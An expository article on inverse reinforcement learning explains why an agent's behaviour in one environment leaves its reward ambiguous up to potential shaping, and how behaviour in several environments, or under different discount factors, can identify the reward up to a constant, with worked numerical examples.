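# Identifying an agent's reward function from its behaviour in several environments

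## What is a reward function, and how is one inferred from behaviour?

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an agent acts to collect a large total over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function from the behaviour of an agent, which may be a person, a firm, an animal or a program. Many different reward functions usually fit an agent's behaviour in one environment, so researchers have become interested in observing the same agent in several.

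### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all of this work uses a model called a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in one of a set of states and picks one of a set of actions. A transition law gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a reward, r(s, a), which depends on the state s and the action a. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

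The states, the actions, the transition law and the discount factor together make up the environment. The reward function stands apart from it. (Textbooks often draw the line elsewhere and treat the reward as something the environment hands to the agent. When the reward is the one unknown, it is easier to keep it separate.)

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives an example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The example has two states, high and low battery charge. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the charge is low, return to its dock to recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery runs out during a search, the robot receives a reward of −3, and someone has to rescue it before it starts again with a high charge.

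The chapter doesn't specify most of the numbers, so we assume the following values. A successful step of searching brings in 2 cans on average and a step of waiting brings in 1. A search that starts on a high charge leaves the charge low half the time. A search that starts on a low charge ends in a rescue half the time, so its average reward is half of 2 plus half of −3, or −0.5. Recharging earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9.

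A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. One policy for the robot is to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low. The value function of a policy gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onward. Here it has two entries, and each must equal the reward now plus 0.9 times the average value of the state that comes next:

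V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ V(high) + ½ V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

The solution is about 13.8 for a high charge and 12.4 for a low one. The same arithmetic gives a long-run value Q(s, a) for each action, which is the reward for taking a in state s plus the discounted value of following the policy afterwards. On a low charge, recharging has a long-run value of 12.4, waiting 12.2 and searching 11.3. On a high charge, searching has a value of 13.8 and waiting 13.4. The policy chooses the action with the highest value in both states, so it is optimal.

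### Turning the problem around

Suppose an observer knows how the battery behaves and sees what the robot does, but doesn't know its rewards. The observer must infer five numbers, one for each action available in each state, from the fact that the robot searches when its charge is high and recharges when its charge is low. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the data in such problems as a log of states, actions and next states, with the rewards missing. Its examples include economists watching workers choose between job offers, health researchers studying how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and engineers recording expert pilots.

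Control engineers were the first to ask how to infer a reward function from behaviour, though they usually speak of costs rather than rewards. In one of their classic problems, a system moves according to linear equations, and the cost is quadratic in both the system's deviation from its target and the effort used to correct it. The best controller for such a problem is a linear rule. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked the reverse question of which quadratic costs make a given linear rule optimal. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) recounts that he found a necessary and sufficient condition for a linear rule to be optimal in a problem of this kind. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, when they tried to recover people's and firms' utility functions from their choices.

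Russell (1998) introduced the question to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) provided the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and found that it is large. As a rule of thumb, they chose the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from its competitors, which turns the search into a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. The rule is sensible, but nothing guarantees that it selects the agent's actual reward function.

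### Two models of the agent

An observer can infer rewards from behaviour only by assuming some link between the two. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call this link a behavioural model. They point out that the relation between human preferences and behaviour is very complex, so any simple model of it may be wrong. Most of the theory uses two simple models.

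Ng and Russell assumed a strictly optimal agent, which always takes an action with the highest long-run value. Its choices show which action is best in each state, but not how much better it is than the next best. The robot that always recharges when its charge is low would behave the same whether waiting were worth 12.2 or 2.

An entropy-regularised agent takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often. Formally, it maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus at every step for keeping its choices spread out. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy in the current state. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all the actions are equally likely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the resulting policy. Writing π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s,

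π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. The long-run value is built as before, from the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Here P(s′|s, a) is the transition law. The value function V now includes the future entropy bonuses and equals V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ), a smoothed maximum of Q(s, b) over actions b.

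The number λ is called the temperature, and lowering it makes the agent favour the better actions more strongly. At λ = 1, the robot with a low charge recharges 42% of the time, waits 42% of the time and searches 16% of the time. Waiting is as likely as recharging here because the bonus also changes the long-run values. At λ = 0.1, the robot recharges 91% of the time, waits about 9% of the time and searches on roughly one in 80,000 visits to the low-charge state. As λ approaches zero, the agent becomes strictly optimal.

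For an observer the useful thing about this second agent is that its hesitation is informative. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another and taking logarithms gives

λ log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

So an observer who knows the temperature can calculate how much better one action is than another, not only which is best. At λ = 0.1, odds of 91 to 9 for recharging over waiting correspond to a gap of about 0.24 in long-run value. But Q combines the immediate reward with the value of everything that follows the action, and the choice frequencies don't separate the two.

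Economists have used the same formula for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, but they explain the agent's behaviour differently. In their model, each action at each step carries a small private gain or loss that the observer cannot see, and the agent always takes the best action once these shocks are included. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the choices look random from outside and follow exactly the formula above. Kang proves that the two models produce the same policy when their scales are matched, so no record of states and actions could tell them apart. The economists' model seems easier to believe, because it doesn't require people to randomise on purpose, only to have reasons the observer missed. However, the shocks must still have the right distribution and be independent across actions and steps.

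### Knowing the policy and having a sample of it

The formulas above assume that the policy is known, but in practice an observer has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. For an entropy-regularised agent, the observer can estimate π(a|s) as the fraction of visits to state s on which the agent took action a. Cao and colleagues note that this fraction converges to the true probability as the record grows, provided the agent keeps returning to every state. The observer can estimate the transition law by counting in the same way, if it is not already known. Cao and colleagues therefore treat estimation as a separate problem and ask what can be inferred about the reward once the policy is fully known, as does most of the theory in this area. A fully known policy gives the observer more information than a finite record could, so any ambiguity that remains cannot be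 resolved by collecting more data from that environment.

With a short record, the estimated probabilities can be poor where the formula is sensitive to errors in them. If the robot with λ = 0.1 visits the low-charge state a hundred times, the observer should see it wait about nine times, give or take three, which is enough to estimate the gap between waiting and recharging fairly well. But the observer will almost certainly see no searches. The estimated probability of searching is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the observer learns only that searching on a low charge is much worse than recharging.

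With a strictly optimal agent, the difficulty is instead that it may never enter some states, so its record does not show what it would do there. If each state has a single best action, one visit reveals it and further visits add nothing. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it unrealistic to assume that an observer sees the full policy when some states cannot be reached from where the agent starts. They require only how often the agent occupies each state, and they extend their results to sample trajectories.

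### Why recover the reward at all?

Imitation learning is a more direct way to reproduce what an expert does. It fits a policy to the demonstrations without inferring a reward function. This can be entirely adequate in an unchanging environment. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that when the same task comes up repeatedly, a learner that has seen one full demonstration can simply repeat it.

A copied policy can do badly when the environment changes. Suppose the robot's dock develops a fault, so that an attempt to recharge now works only one time in ten. A copy of the old policy, which was a good response to a working dock, still goes to the dock whenever the charge is low and stays there trying. From a low charge, that policy is now worth 2.8. The rewards have not changed, so someone who knows them can solve the problem again with the new transition law and find that the robot should stop recharging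 and wait for cans, which is worth 10.

Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who made it in 1976 against the large statistical models then used to judge economic policy. Those models summarised how households and firms had behaved in the past. But households and firms choose their behaviour based on the rules they live under, so a change in the rules changes the behaviour, and the fitted pattern fails just when a government wants to use it. The forecaster needs to find whatever stays fixed through the change. Cao and colleagues give this as the reason to look for the specific rewards an agent faces, even when another reward function would reproduce its present behaviour equally well.

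The argument assumes that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. This cannot be true of everything a person wants, since going for coffee and driving to work have different goals. Amin and colleagues therefore split the reward into two parts. One part is specific to the task, and the observer knows it. The other part is unknown but the same in every task. It covers concerns such as staying healthy, staying solvent, and keeping within the law and the person's own morals. They define a task as an environment together with a known extra reward.

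Their example of why the unknown part matters is a self-driving car learning to parallel park. Writing a reward for ending up in the space is easy, but a car that pursues only that reward may park neatly and still box in the cars on either side. Consideration for other road users is hard to write down, but it shows in how a person drives. A car that had learned it correctly could also apply it on roads and in manoeuvres that nobody had demonstrated.

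## Why does behaviour in one environment leave the reward ambiguous?

Even when an agent's policy in one environment is fully known, more than one reward function can explain it. Some differences between these reward functions don't affect behaviour in any environment. Others don't affect it in the observed environment but would change it elsewhere, so a reward function inferred from one environment may not be useful in others.

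### Which differences matter

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if an agent would act the same under either one in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition law and discount factor. No experiment can separate equivalent reward functions, and there is no need to, because they represent the same incentives.

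Adding a constant c to every reward is harmless in this sense. Every policy then collects c/(1 − γ) more in total, so their ranking stays the same. For a strictly optimal agent, multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless too, like switching from dollars to cents. Amin and Singh prove that nothing else is harmless when an agent is strictly optimal and its rewards depend only on the state. They therefore shift and rescale each reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and two reward functions are equivalent exactly when they match in this form. (They set aside the agent that gets the same reward everywhere. It is indifferent between all policies, so it could behave like any other agent in any number of environments.)

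An entropy-regularised agent's behaviour reveals a bit more about its reward. Its policy depends on the ratio of its rewards to its temperature, so if every reward doubles at a fixed temperature, the agent favours the better actions more strongly. An observer who knows the temperature can detect this, which leaves an added constant as the only harmless difference between rewards. If the temperature is unknown, the scale is ambiguous again, because doubling the temperature along with the rewards leaves the policy unchanged.

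Amin and Singh illustrate the harmful kind of ambiguity with a maze. From any starting point, the agent takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. x may be the only square with a reward, or another square y may have a smaller one, with the agent passing through y whenever a shortest path to x includes it. Both explanations fit every step the agent takes. When the walls are moved, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives the observer some idea of how the two rewards compare.

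Whether ambiguity is harmful also depends on how the reward function will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats ambiguity as unproblematic if all the compatible reward functions lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. For example, an observer who watches an entropy-regularised agent and wants to outperform it in the same environment can use any of the compatible reward functions, since they all agree on which actions are best. To predict behaviour in a new environment, the observer must also resolve any differences between these functions that would change the prediction.

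### One reward function for every value function

For an entropy-regularised agent, Cao and colleagues work out exactly which reward functions fit. Their starting point is the agent's choice formula. V(s) is λ times the logarithm of the sum in its denominator, so the formula shortens to π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

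where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state after action a in state s. Solving for the reward,

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows everything on the right except the value function V. If someone told the observer what each state was worth to the agent, the rewards would follow immediately. But the policy puts no restriction on V. The theorem is that for any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward function that yields the observed policy and has v as its value function:

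r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

To check this, suppose an agent with this reward function assigns each state s the value v(s). The long-run value of action a is then r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)], which simplifies to λ log π(a|s) + v(s) because the γ terms cancel. The smoothed maximum of these values over the actions is v(s) + λ log Σ_b π(b|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines a value function. An action's long-run value minus v(s) is λ log π(a|s), so the agent chooses each action with the observed probability.

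The solution v is unique. Suppose V also solves the equation, and let d be the largest amount by which V exceeds v in any state. The long-run values computed from V then exceed those computed from v by at most γd. The smoothed maxima of these two sets of values are V and v, so d is at most γd. Since γ is below 1, d cannot be positive, which means V never exceeds v. The same argument with V and v swapped shows that v never exceeds V, so the two are equal.

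Cao and colleagues also reach this conclusion by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The policy gives k probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent. That leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n rewards free, one for each state. The can-collecting robot has five unknown rewards, and its policy gives one independent probability when the charge is high and two when it is low, so two rewards remain free. Giving the agent more actions doesn't reduce the ambiguity, because each new action adds as many unknown rewards as independent probabilities.

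These n rewards remain free because the policy doesn't separate an action's immediate reward from the value of the state it leads to. A robot may go to its dock because docking itself is rewarded, or only because a full battery lets it search. It makes the same choices if a larger immediate reward for docking is offset by a lower value for the state that follows.

### Potential shaping

Take two reward functions that yield the same policy in the same environment, one with value function v₁ and the other with v₂. If we subtract one from the other, the term λ log π(a|s) cancels. With w = v₁ − v₂, what remains is

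w(s) − γE[w(s′)]

Adding a term of this form to a reward function is called potential shaping, and w is the potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 for a different purpose. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learning program towards its goal, and the program may then learn to collect the extras and neglect the goal. Extras of this form are safe. (Their formula has the opposite signs, which makes no difference, since w can be any function.)

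Shaping does not change the agent's behaviour because its terms cancel over time. At each step, shaping adds w(s) for the current state and subtracts γw(s′) for the next. One step later it adds w(s′), which is discounted by γ and so cancels the earlier subtraction. Over an infinite path, only w at the starting state remains, and the agent receives that whatever it does. Kang proves the same for the entropy-regularised agent by showing that shaping raises the long-run value of every action in state s by w(s), so the choice probabilities do not change.

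The set of all potential-shaping terms in an environment is its shaping space. It has n dimensions, matching the n free rewards in the count. One dimension is harmless because setting w to the same number c in every state only adds the constant (1 − γ)c to the reward. The other n − 1 dimensions cause problems when the environment changes. Their terms depend on the transition law through E[w(s′)], so a term from one environment's shaping space generally lies outside another's and changes what the agent does there.

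For an entropy-regularised agent, two reward functions give the same policy in an environment if and only if their difference lies in that environment's shaping space. Kang traces this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. The result doesn't depend much on how the agent randomises. Skalse and colleagues find the same ambiguity for an agent that calculates long-run values as a strictly optimal agent would, with no entropy bonus, and then chooses among actions with the exponential formula. A strictly optimal agent's behaviour leaves the reward more ambiguous, because its choices constrain the reward only through inequalities. Rewards that may depend on the next state add another ambiguity.

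### A two-state example

Environment A has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Both actions always succeed, and γ = 0.9. The agent's true reward is 1 for either action in state 1 and 0 for either action in state 0.

A strictly optimal agent moves from state 0 to state 1 and stays there. For an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1, state 1 is worth 1 more than state 0, so an action that leads to state 1 has a long-run value 0.9 higher than one that leads to state 0. The agent picks the action that leads to state 1 ("move" in state 0, "stay" in state 1) with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)), or about 71%.

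Now shape the reward with the potential v = (0, 1), which is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. The term v(s) − 0.9 v(s′) comes to:

- 0 for staying in state 0
- 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for moving from state 0 to state 1
- 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for staying in state 1
- 1 − 0 = 1 for moving from state 1 to state 0

The new rewards, in the same order, are 0, −0.9, 1.1 and 2. They lead to the same policy, even though they seem to describe a different agent, one that dislikes going to state 1 and gets its largest reward for leaving. In state 1, the long-run value of "stay" rises from 13.07 to 14.07 and that of "move" rises from 12.17 to 13.17. Both rise by 1, so "stay" is still better by 0.9.

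The two reward functions lead to different behaviour once the environment changes. Suppose a fault disables both actions, so that the agent stays where it is whatever it picks. Under the true reward, it has no reason to prefer either action and picks each half the time. Under the shaped reward, it would pick "stay" 71% of the time in state 0 and "move" 71% of the time in state 1. An observer who had settled on the shaped reward would therefore wrongly expect the agent to reverse its old habits.

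### How methods pick one reward function

Most IRL algorithms return a single reward function despite this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues note that researchers commonly add constraints or assumptions until only one candidate is left.

Without such a rule, an algorithm can stop at any reward in the set. Cao and colleagues generated a random environment with 10 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.95. They gave an optimiser the exact policy and transition law, so there was no sampling error, but it had to find 50 rewards from only 40 independent action probabilities. They ran it from six random starting points. The errors in the fitted action probabilities were on the order of one in ten thousand, but the recovered rewards were wrong.

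Ng and Russell's rule maximises the gap between the observed policy and its competitors, but it also penalises the size of the rewards so that most come out as zero. Amin and Singh tested it on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes, each with a range of penalty weights, and first applied the rule to behaviour from one maze at a time. Even with the best maze and penalty weight, chosen with hindsight, the inferred reward on the worst square was off by more than 5, over half the largest true reward.

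Other methods make this choice implicitly. Maximum entropy IRL, a widely used family of methods, assumes that a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues compare this with the entropy-regularised agent and conclude that it amounts to assuming a constant value function. In effect, the method treats the agent as choosing by immediate reward alone. Kang makes the same criticism for environments with random transitions.

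Setting v to zero in the theorem gives the reward λ log π(a|s), which is λ times the logarithm of the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that searching among rewards of this form is equivalent to imitation learning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrations. Such a reward transfers poorly. Every state has value zero, so it makes no difference where an action leads, and the reward yields the old policy under any transition law. With this reward, the robot would visit its broken dock as often as it visited the working one.

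IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues published in 2021, fits the long-run values Q to the observed choices and then computes the reward from them. Kang shows that the part of its objective that measures fit has the same value for every reward function in the set. A penalty on large rewards then determines which one IQ-Learn returns, but the agent's behaviour provides no evidence that its rewards are small. Any tie-breaking rule of this kind would return the same answer if the agent's true reward were some other member of the set, so it can't identify the true reward.

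An assumption about the agent's reward can reduce or remove the ambiguity if it is true. Adversarial IRL, for example, assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and can then recover it up to a constant if the environment meets some further conditions. Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, called an anchor. For instance, they might set the reward for leaving a market to zero. Kang proves that an anchor is enough to identify the reward. Substituting the known rewards into the formula for r(s, a) gives an equation with a single solution for the value function, which then determines all the other rewards.

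A natural choice in environment A is to anchor on "stay" by setting its reward to 0 in both states. The only reward function left then gives 9 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and −9 for moving back. The true reward of 1 per step in state 1 is worth 10 in total to an agent that stays there. Since the anchor sets the reward for staying to 0, this total becomes a reward for moving to state 1, discounted by one step to 9.

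The table compares this reward function with the others for λ = 1. The last two rows give the probability that the agent picks "move" in state 0.

| | True reward | Shaped with v = (0, 1) | Logarithm of the policy | "Stay" anchored at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0, stay | 0 | 0 | −1.24 | 0 |
| State 0, move | 0 | −0.9 | −0.34 | 9 |
| State 1, stay | 1 | 1.1 | −0.34 | 0 |
| State 1, move | 1 | 2 | −1.24 | −9 |
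| "Move" in environment A | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| "Move" with both actions disabled | 50% | 29% | 71% | 99.99% |

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, arguing that it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. This seems right for behaviour in the observed environment, where some anchored reward function fits any policy. For predictions about other environments, however, the anchor is a factual assumption about the agent. In environment A this assumption is false, since staying in state 1 gives a reward of 1, and no amount of data from environment A would reveal the error.

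## How can a second environment settle the reward?

Behaviour in one environment doesn't show whether the can-collecting robot goes to its dock because docking itself is rewarded or only because it fills the battery. In a second environment, the dock has a fault, so docking no longer reliably fills the battery, but any reward for docking itself is unchanged. The robot still has a reason to dock if docking itself is rewarded, but much less reason if only the full battery matters. Its behaviour there therefore helps to separate the immediate reward for docking from the value of the state that docking leads to.

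Cao and colleagues formalised this idea for entropy-regularised agents. They proved that if two environments differ enough, an agent's policies in both determine its reward up to a constant. They state the theorem for two agents who share a reward function, but the same mathematics applies to one agent before and after its environment changes.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and computer science, presents changing the agent's environment as an option for researchers who can experiment on their subjects. But the observer doesn't have to cause the change. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) points out that the economy is always changing. A person who adapts to it while keeping the same reward function reveals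 policies for several environments.

### What two shaping spaces share

Behaviour in one environment identifies the true reward only up to a term from that environment's shaping space. A reward function that fits the behaviour in two environments can therefore differ from the true one only by a term in the intersection of their shaping spaces. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) states this result.

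Every shaping space contains the constants, so the intersection does too. If the intersection contains nothing else, behaviour in the two environments identifies the reward up to a constant. Adding any other element of the intersection changes the reward without changing behaviour in either environment.

With two states and two actions, a reward function is a list of four numbers, or a point in four-dimensional space. Each environment's shaping space is a plane through the origin that contains the line of constant rewards. Two different planes that contain this line meet only there, so any second environment with a different shaping space is enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. With more states, the shaping spaces have more dimensions, and two different ones can share more than the constants.

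### Writing the reward twice

To find the intersection, write the same reward function once for each environment, using the formula that gives the reward in terms of the policy and the value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)]

r(s, a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

Here E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state under the two transition laws. Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates the reward:

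(v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)]) − (v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]) = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s)

The observer knows the right-hand side, and the left-hand side is linear in the unknown values. Each state-action pair gives one equation, so |S| states and |A| actions give |A||S| equations in 2|S| unknowns. Once the observer has solved them for v₁, the first formula gives the reward.

The true value functions solve this system. Suppose another pair of functions solves it too, and let w₁ and w₂ be the differences between that pair and the true one. The right-hand sides cancel, which leaves

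w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for every s and a

The left-hand side of this equation is a shaping term of the first environment, and the right-hand side is a shaping term of the second. Its solutions therefore describe exactly the terms the two shaping spaces share.

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if this equation can hold only when at least one of w₁ and w₂ is constant. If one is constant, so is the other. Suppose w₂ is constant. Then the right-hand side is a fixed number k, so the left-hand side must equal k in every state. In the state where w₁ is largest, the left-hand side is at least (1 − γ₁) times that largest value, because the average of w₁ over next states cannot exceed its maximum. Similarly, in the state where w₁ is smallest, the left-hand side is at most (1 − γ₁) times the smallest value. The largest value therefore cannot exceed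 the smallest, so w₁ is constant.

Cao and colleagues expect the condition to hold as long as the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects, since there are usually many more equations than unknowns. They conclude that two environments are typically enough.

### The rank condition

Rolland and colleagues replace this condition with an equivalent test that a computer can run directly. They object that the condition is hard to check in its original form, and note that Cao and colleagues did not check it in their own experiments.

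For each action a, let T¹ₐ be the transition matrix of the first environment. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of going from s to s′ after action a. Let T²ₐ be the same for the second environment, and let I be the identity matrix. Multiplying I − γ₁T¹ₐ by the list of values v₁ gives v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] for every state at once. Now put the matrices for the two environments side by side, and stack the results for all the actions:

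[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ], with one such block for each action a

The two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. (In the equations above, the second half has a minus sign, but changing the sign of a column doesn't affect the rank.)

The matrix has 2|S| columns, but its rank is at most 2|S| − 1 for any pair of environments, so the test cannot require a unique solution for both value functions. Adding a constant c to every reward raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) in every state without changing either policy, so the equations cannot determine c.

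If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the equation's only solutions are constant w₁ and w₂, so the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, because at any lower rank the equation has a solution in which neither function is constant. Adding the corresponding shaping term to the true reward gives a reward function that yields the same policies in both environments but differs from the true one by more than a constant. The remaining ambiguity is measured by 2|S| minus the rank, which is the number of dimensions that the two shaping spaces share.

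The matrix contains only transition laws and discount factors, so an observer who knows these can run the test before seeing the agent act. If there is more than one state, the agent needs at least two actions, because with only one the matrix has |S| rows and its rank cannot reach 2|S| − 1.

### Three or more environments

With a third environment, Rolland and colleagues set the first formula for the reward equal to both the second and the third. This adds |S| unknowns and |A||S| equations, and the matrix must now have rank 3|S| − 1. Each further environment extends the matrix in the same way. The reward remains ambiguous only by terms that lie in every environment's shaping space, so three environments can identify a reward that no two of them could.

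A small example shows how. Suppose there are four states, the discount factor never changes, and the agent can "stay" or "move". "Stay" always works, and "move" leads to these states:

| "Move" from | First environment | Second environment | Third environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| State 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| State 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Because "stay" has the same effect everywhere, a shared shaping term must come from the same potential w in each environment. If "move" leads to different states in two environments, w must therefore have the same value at both states. Comparing the first two environments gives w(3) = w(4) and w(1) = w(2), but the two pairs can still have different values. The first and third environments still allow w(1) to differ from the other values, and the second and third still allow w(4) to differ. All three environments together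 force the four values to be equal, so w must be constant.

### A worked example

Environment B is the same as the two-state environment A, including its discount factor of 0.9, except that "move" succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Write w for the potential in A and u for the potential in B. Moving from state 0 in B gives the shaping term u(0) − 0.9 × [½u(0) + ½u(1)], or 0.55u(0) − 0.45u(1). The two shaping terms must match for every state and action:

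- Stay in state 0: 0.1w(0) = 0.1u(0)
- Stay in state 1: 0.1w(1) = 0.1u(1)
- Move from state 0: w(0) − 0.9w(1) = 0.55u(0) − 0.45u(1)
- Move from state 1: w(1) − 0.9w(0) = 0.55u(1) − 0.45u(0)

The first two equations make u and w equal. The third then reduces to 0.45w(0) = 0.45w(1), so w is constant, and the fourth adds nothing new. One of the four unknowns remains free, so the rank is 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1. A and B together therefore identify the reward up to a constant.

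An observer can now recover the reward from the policies. With the same true reward as before and λ = 1, the agent picks the action that leads towards state 1 with probability 71.1% in A and 69.4% in B. The logarithms of its action probabilities are:

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, stay | −1.241 | −1.184 |
| State 0, move | −0.341 | −0.366 |
| State 1, stay | −0.341 | −0.366 |
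| State 1, move | −1.241 | −1.184 |

Let v be the value function in A. The equations for "stay" show that state 0 is worth about 0.57 more in A than in B and that state 1 is worth about 0.24 less. Substituting these differences into either equation for "move" gives v(1) − v(0) = 1. The formula for the reward in A then gives −1.24 + 0.1v(0) for both actions in state 0 and −0.24 + 0.1v(0) for both actions in state 1. The value v(0) is still unknown, but it adds the same amount to all four rewards. The observer has therefore learned two facts that behaviour in A alone could not establish: either action earns exactly 1 more in state 1 than in state 0, and the choice of action does not affect the immediate reward.

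The shaped rewards 0, −0.9, 1.1 and 2 explain the agent's behaviour in A perfectly but do not explain its behaviour in B. Part of their difference from the true reward is also a shaping term in B, so it does not affect behaviour there. With the potential (0, 1), this part is 0 for staying in state 0, −0.45 for moving from it, 0.1 for staying in state 1 and 0.55 for moving from it. Subtracting it from the shaped rewards leaves the true reward plus −0.45 for moving from state 0 and +0.45 for moving from state 1. In B, an agent with these rewards would pick the action that leads towards state 1 with probability 67.6%, whereas the observed agent picks it with probability 69.4%.

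The gap is small because the two extra terms partly offset each other. The penalty makes moving to state 1 less attractive, but the bonus for leaving state 1 makes being there more valuable. If the observer knows both policies exactly, any gap is enough. With a sample, the observer would need about 2,700 visits to one state before this gap was twice the standard error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that with finite data, a recovered reward can do badly in a new environment even when the rank condition holds.

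The example also has a built-in check, because the two equations for "move" both determine v(1) − v(0) and must agree. In general, a pair that passes the rank test has |A||S| − 2|S| + 1 more equations than it needs, and two arbitrary policies will usually violate some of them. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, the common reward function either doesn't exist or is identified up to a constant. If it doesn't exist, at least one assumption is wrong. Perhaps the agent's reward changed along with the environment, or the observer has the wrong temperature or transition law.

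### Changing only the discount factor

Two environments can differ only in the discount factor. A more patient agent gives more weight to where an action leads, but the same weight to the action's immediate reward. Comparing its choices with those of a less patient agent can therefore separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows.

With a single transition law, the equation for shared shaping terms becomes

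w₁(s) − w₂(s) = E[γ₁w₁(s′) − γ₂w₂(s′)]

Let z = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂. The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the average of z over next states must be the same for every action. Suppose only constant functions have this property. Then z equals some constant c, so its average is also c, and the equation gives w₁ − w₂ = c. Together with γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ = c, this makes both w₁ and w₂ constant, provided the two discount factors differ.

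The requirement on z is also necessary. If some non-constant z has the same average y(s) after every action, then w₁ = (z − γ₂y)/(γ₁ − γ₂) and w₂ = (z − γ₁y)/(γ₁ − γ₂) solve the equation. They can't both be constant, because z would then be constant too. Rolland and colleagues express the requirement as another rank test, which subtracts each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacks the differences. The resulting matrix must have rank |S| − 1. The agents' particular discount factors don't matter, as long as they differ.

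Environment A passes this test. From state 0, "stay" leads to state 0 and "move" leads to state 1, so z can have the same average after both actions only if z(0) = z(1). Suppose a second agent has the true reward but a discount factor of 0.5. Its probability of picking the action that leads to state 1 is 62%, whereas it would be 52% under the shaped rewards from A. In this example, changing the discount factor distinguishes the rewards much more clearly than making "move" unreliable did.

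Cao and colleagues tried this in the random environment where their optimiser had found wrong rewards from a single policy. They added the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25 to the one for 0.95 and reran the optimiser from the same six starting points. Every run recovered the true reward up to a constant, with some numerical error, about a tenth of the error with one discount factor.

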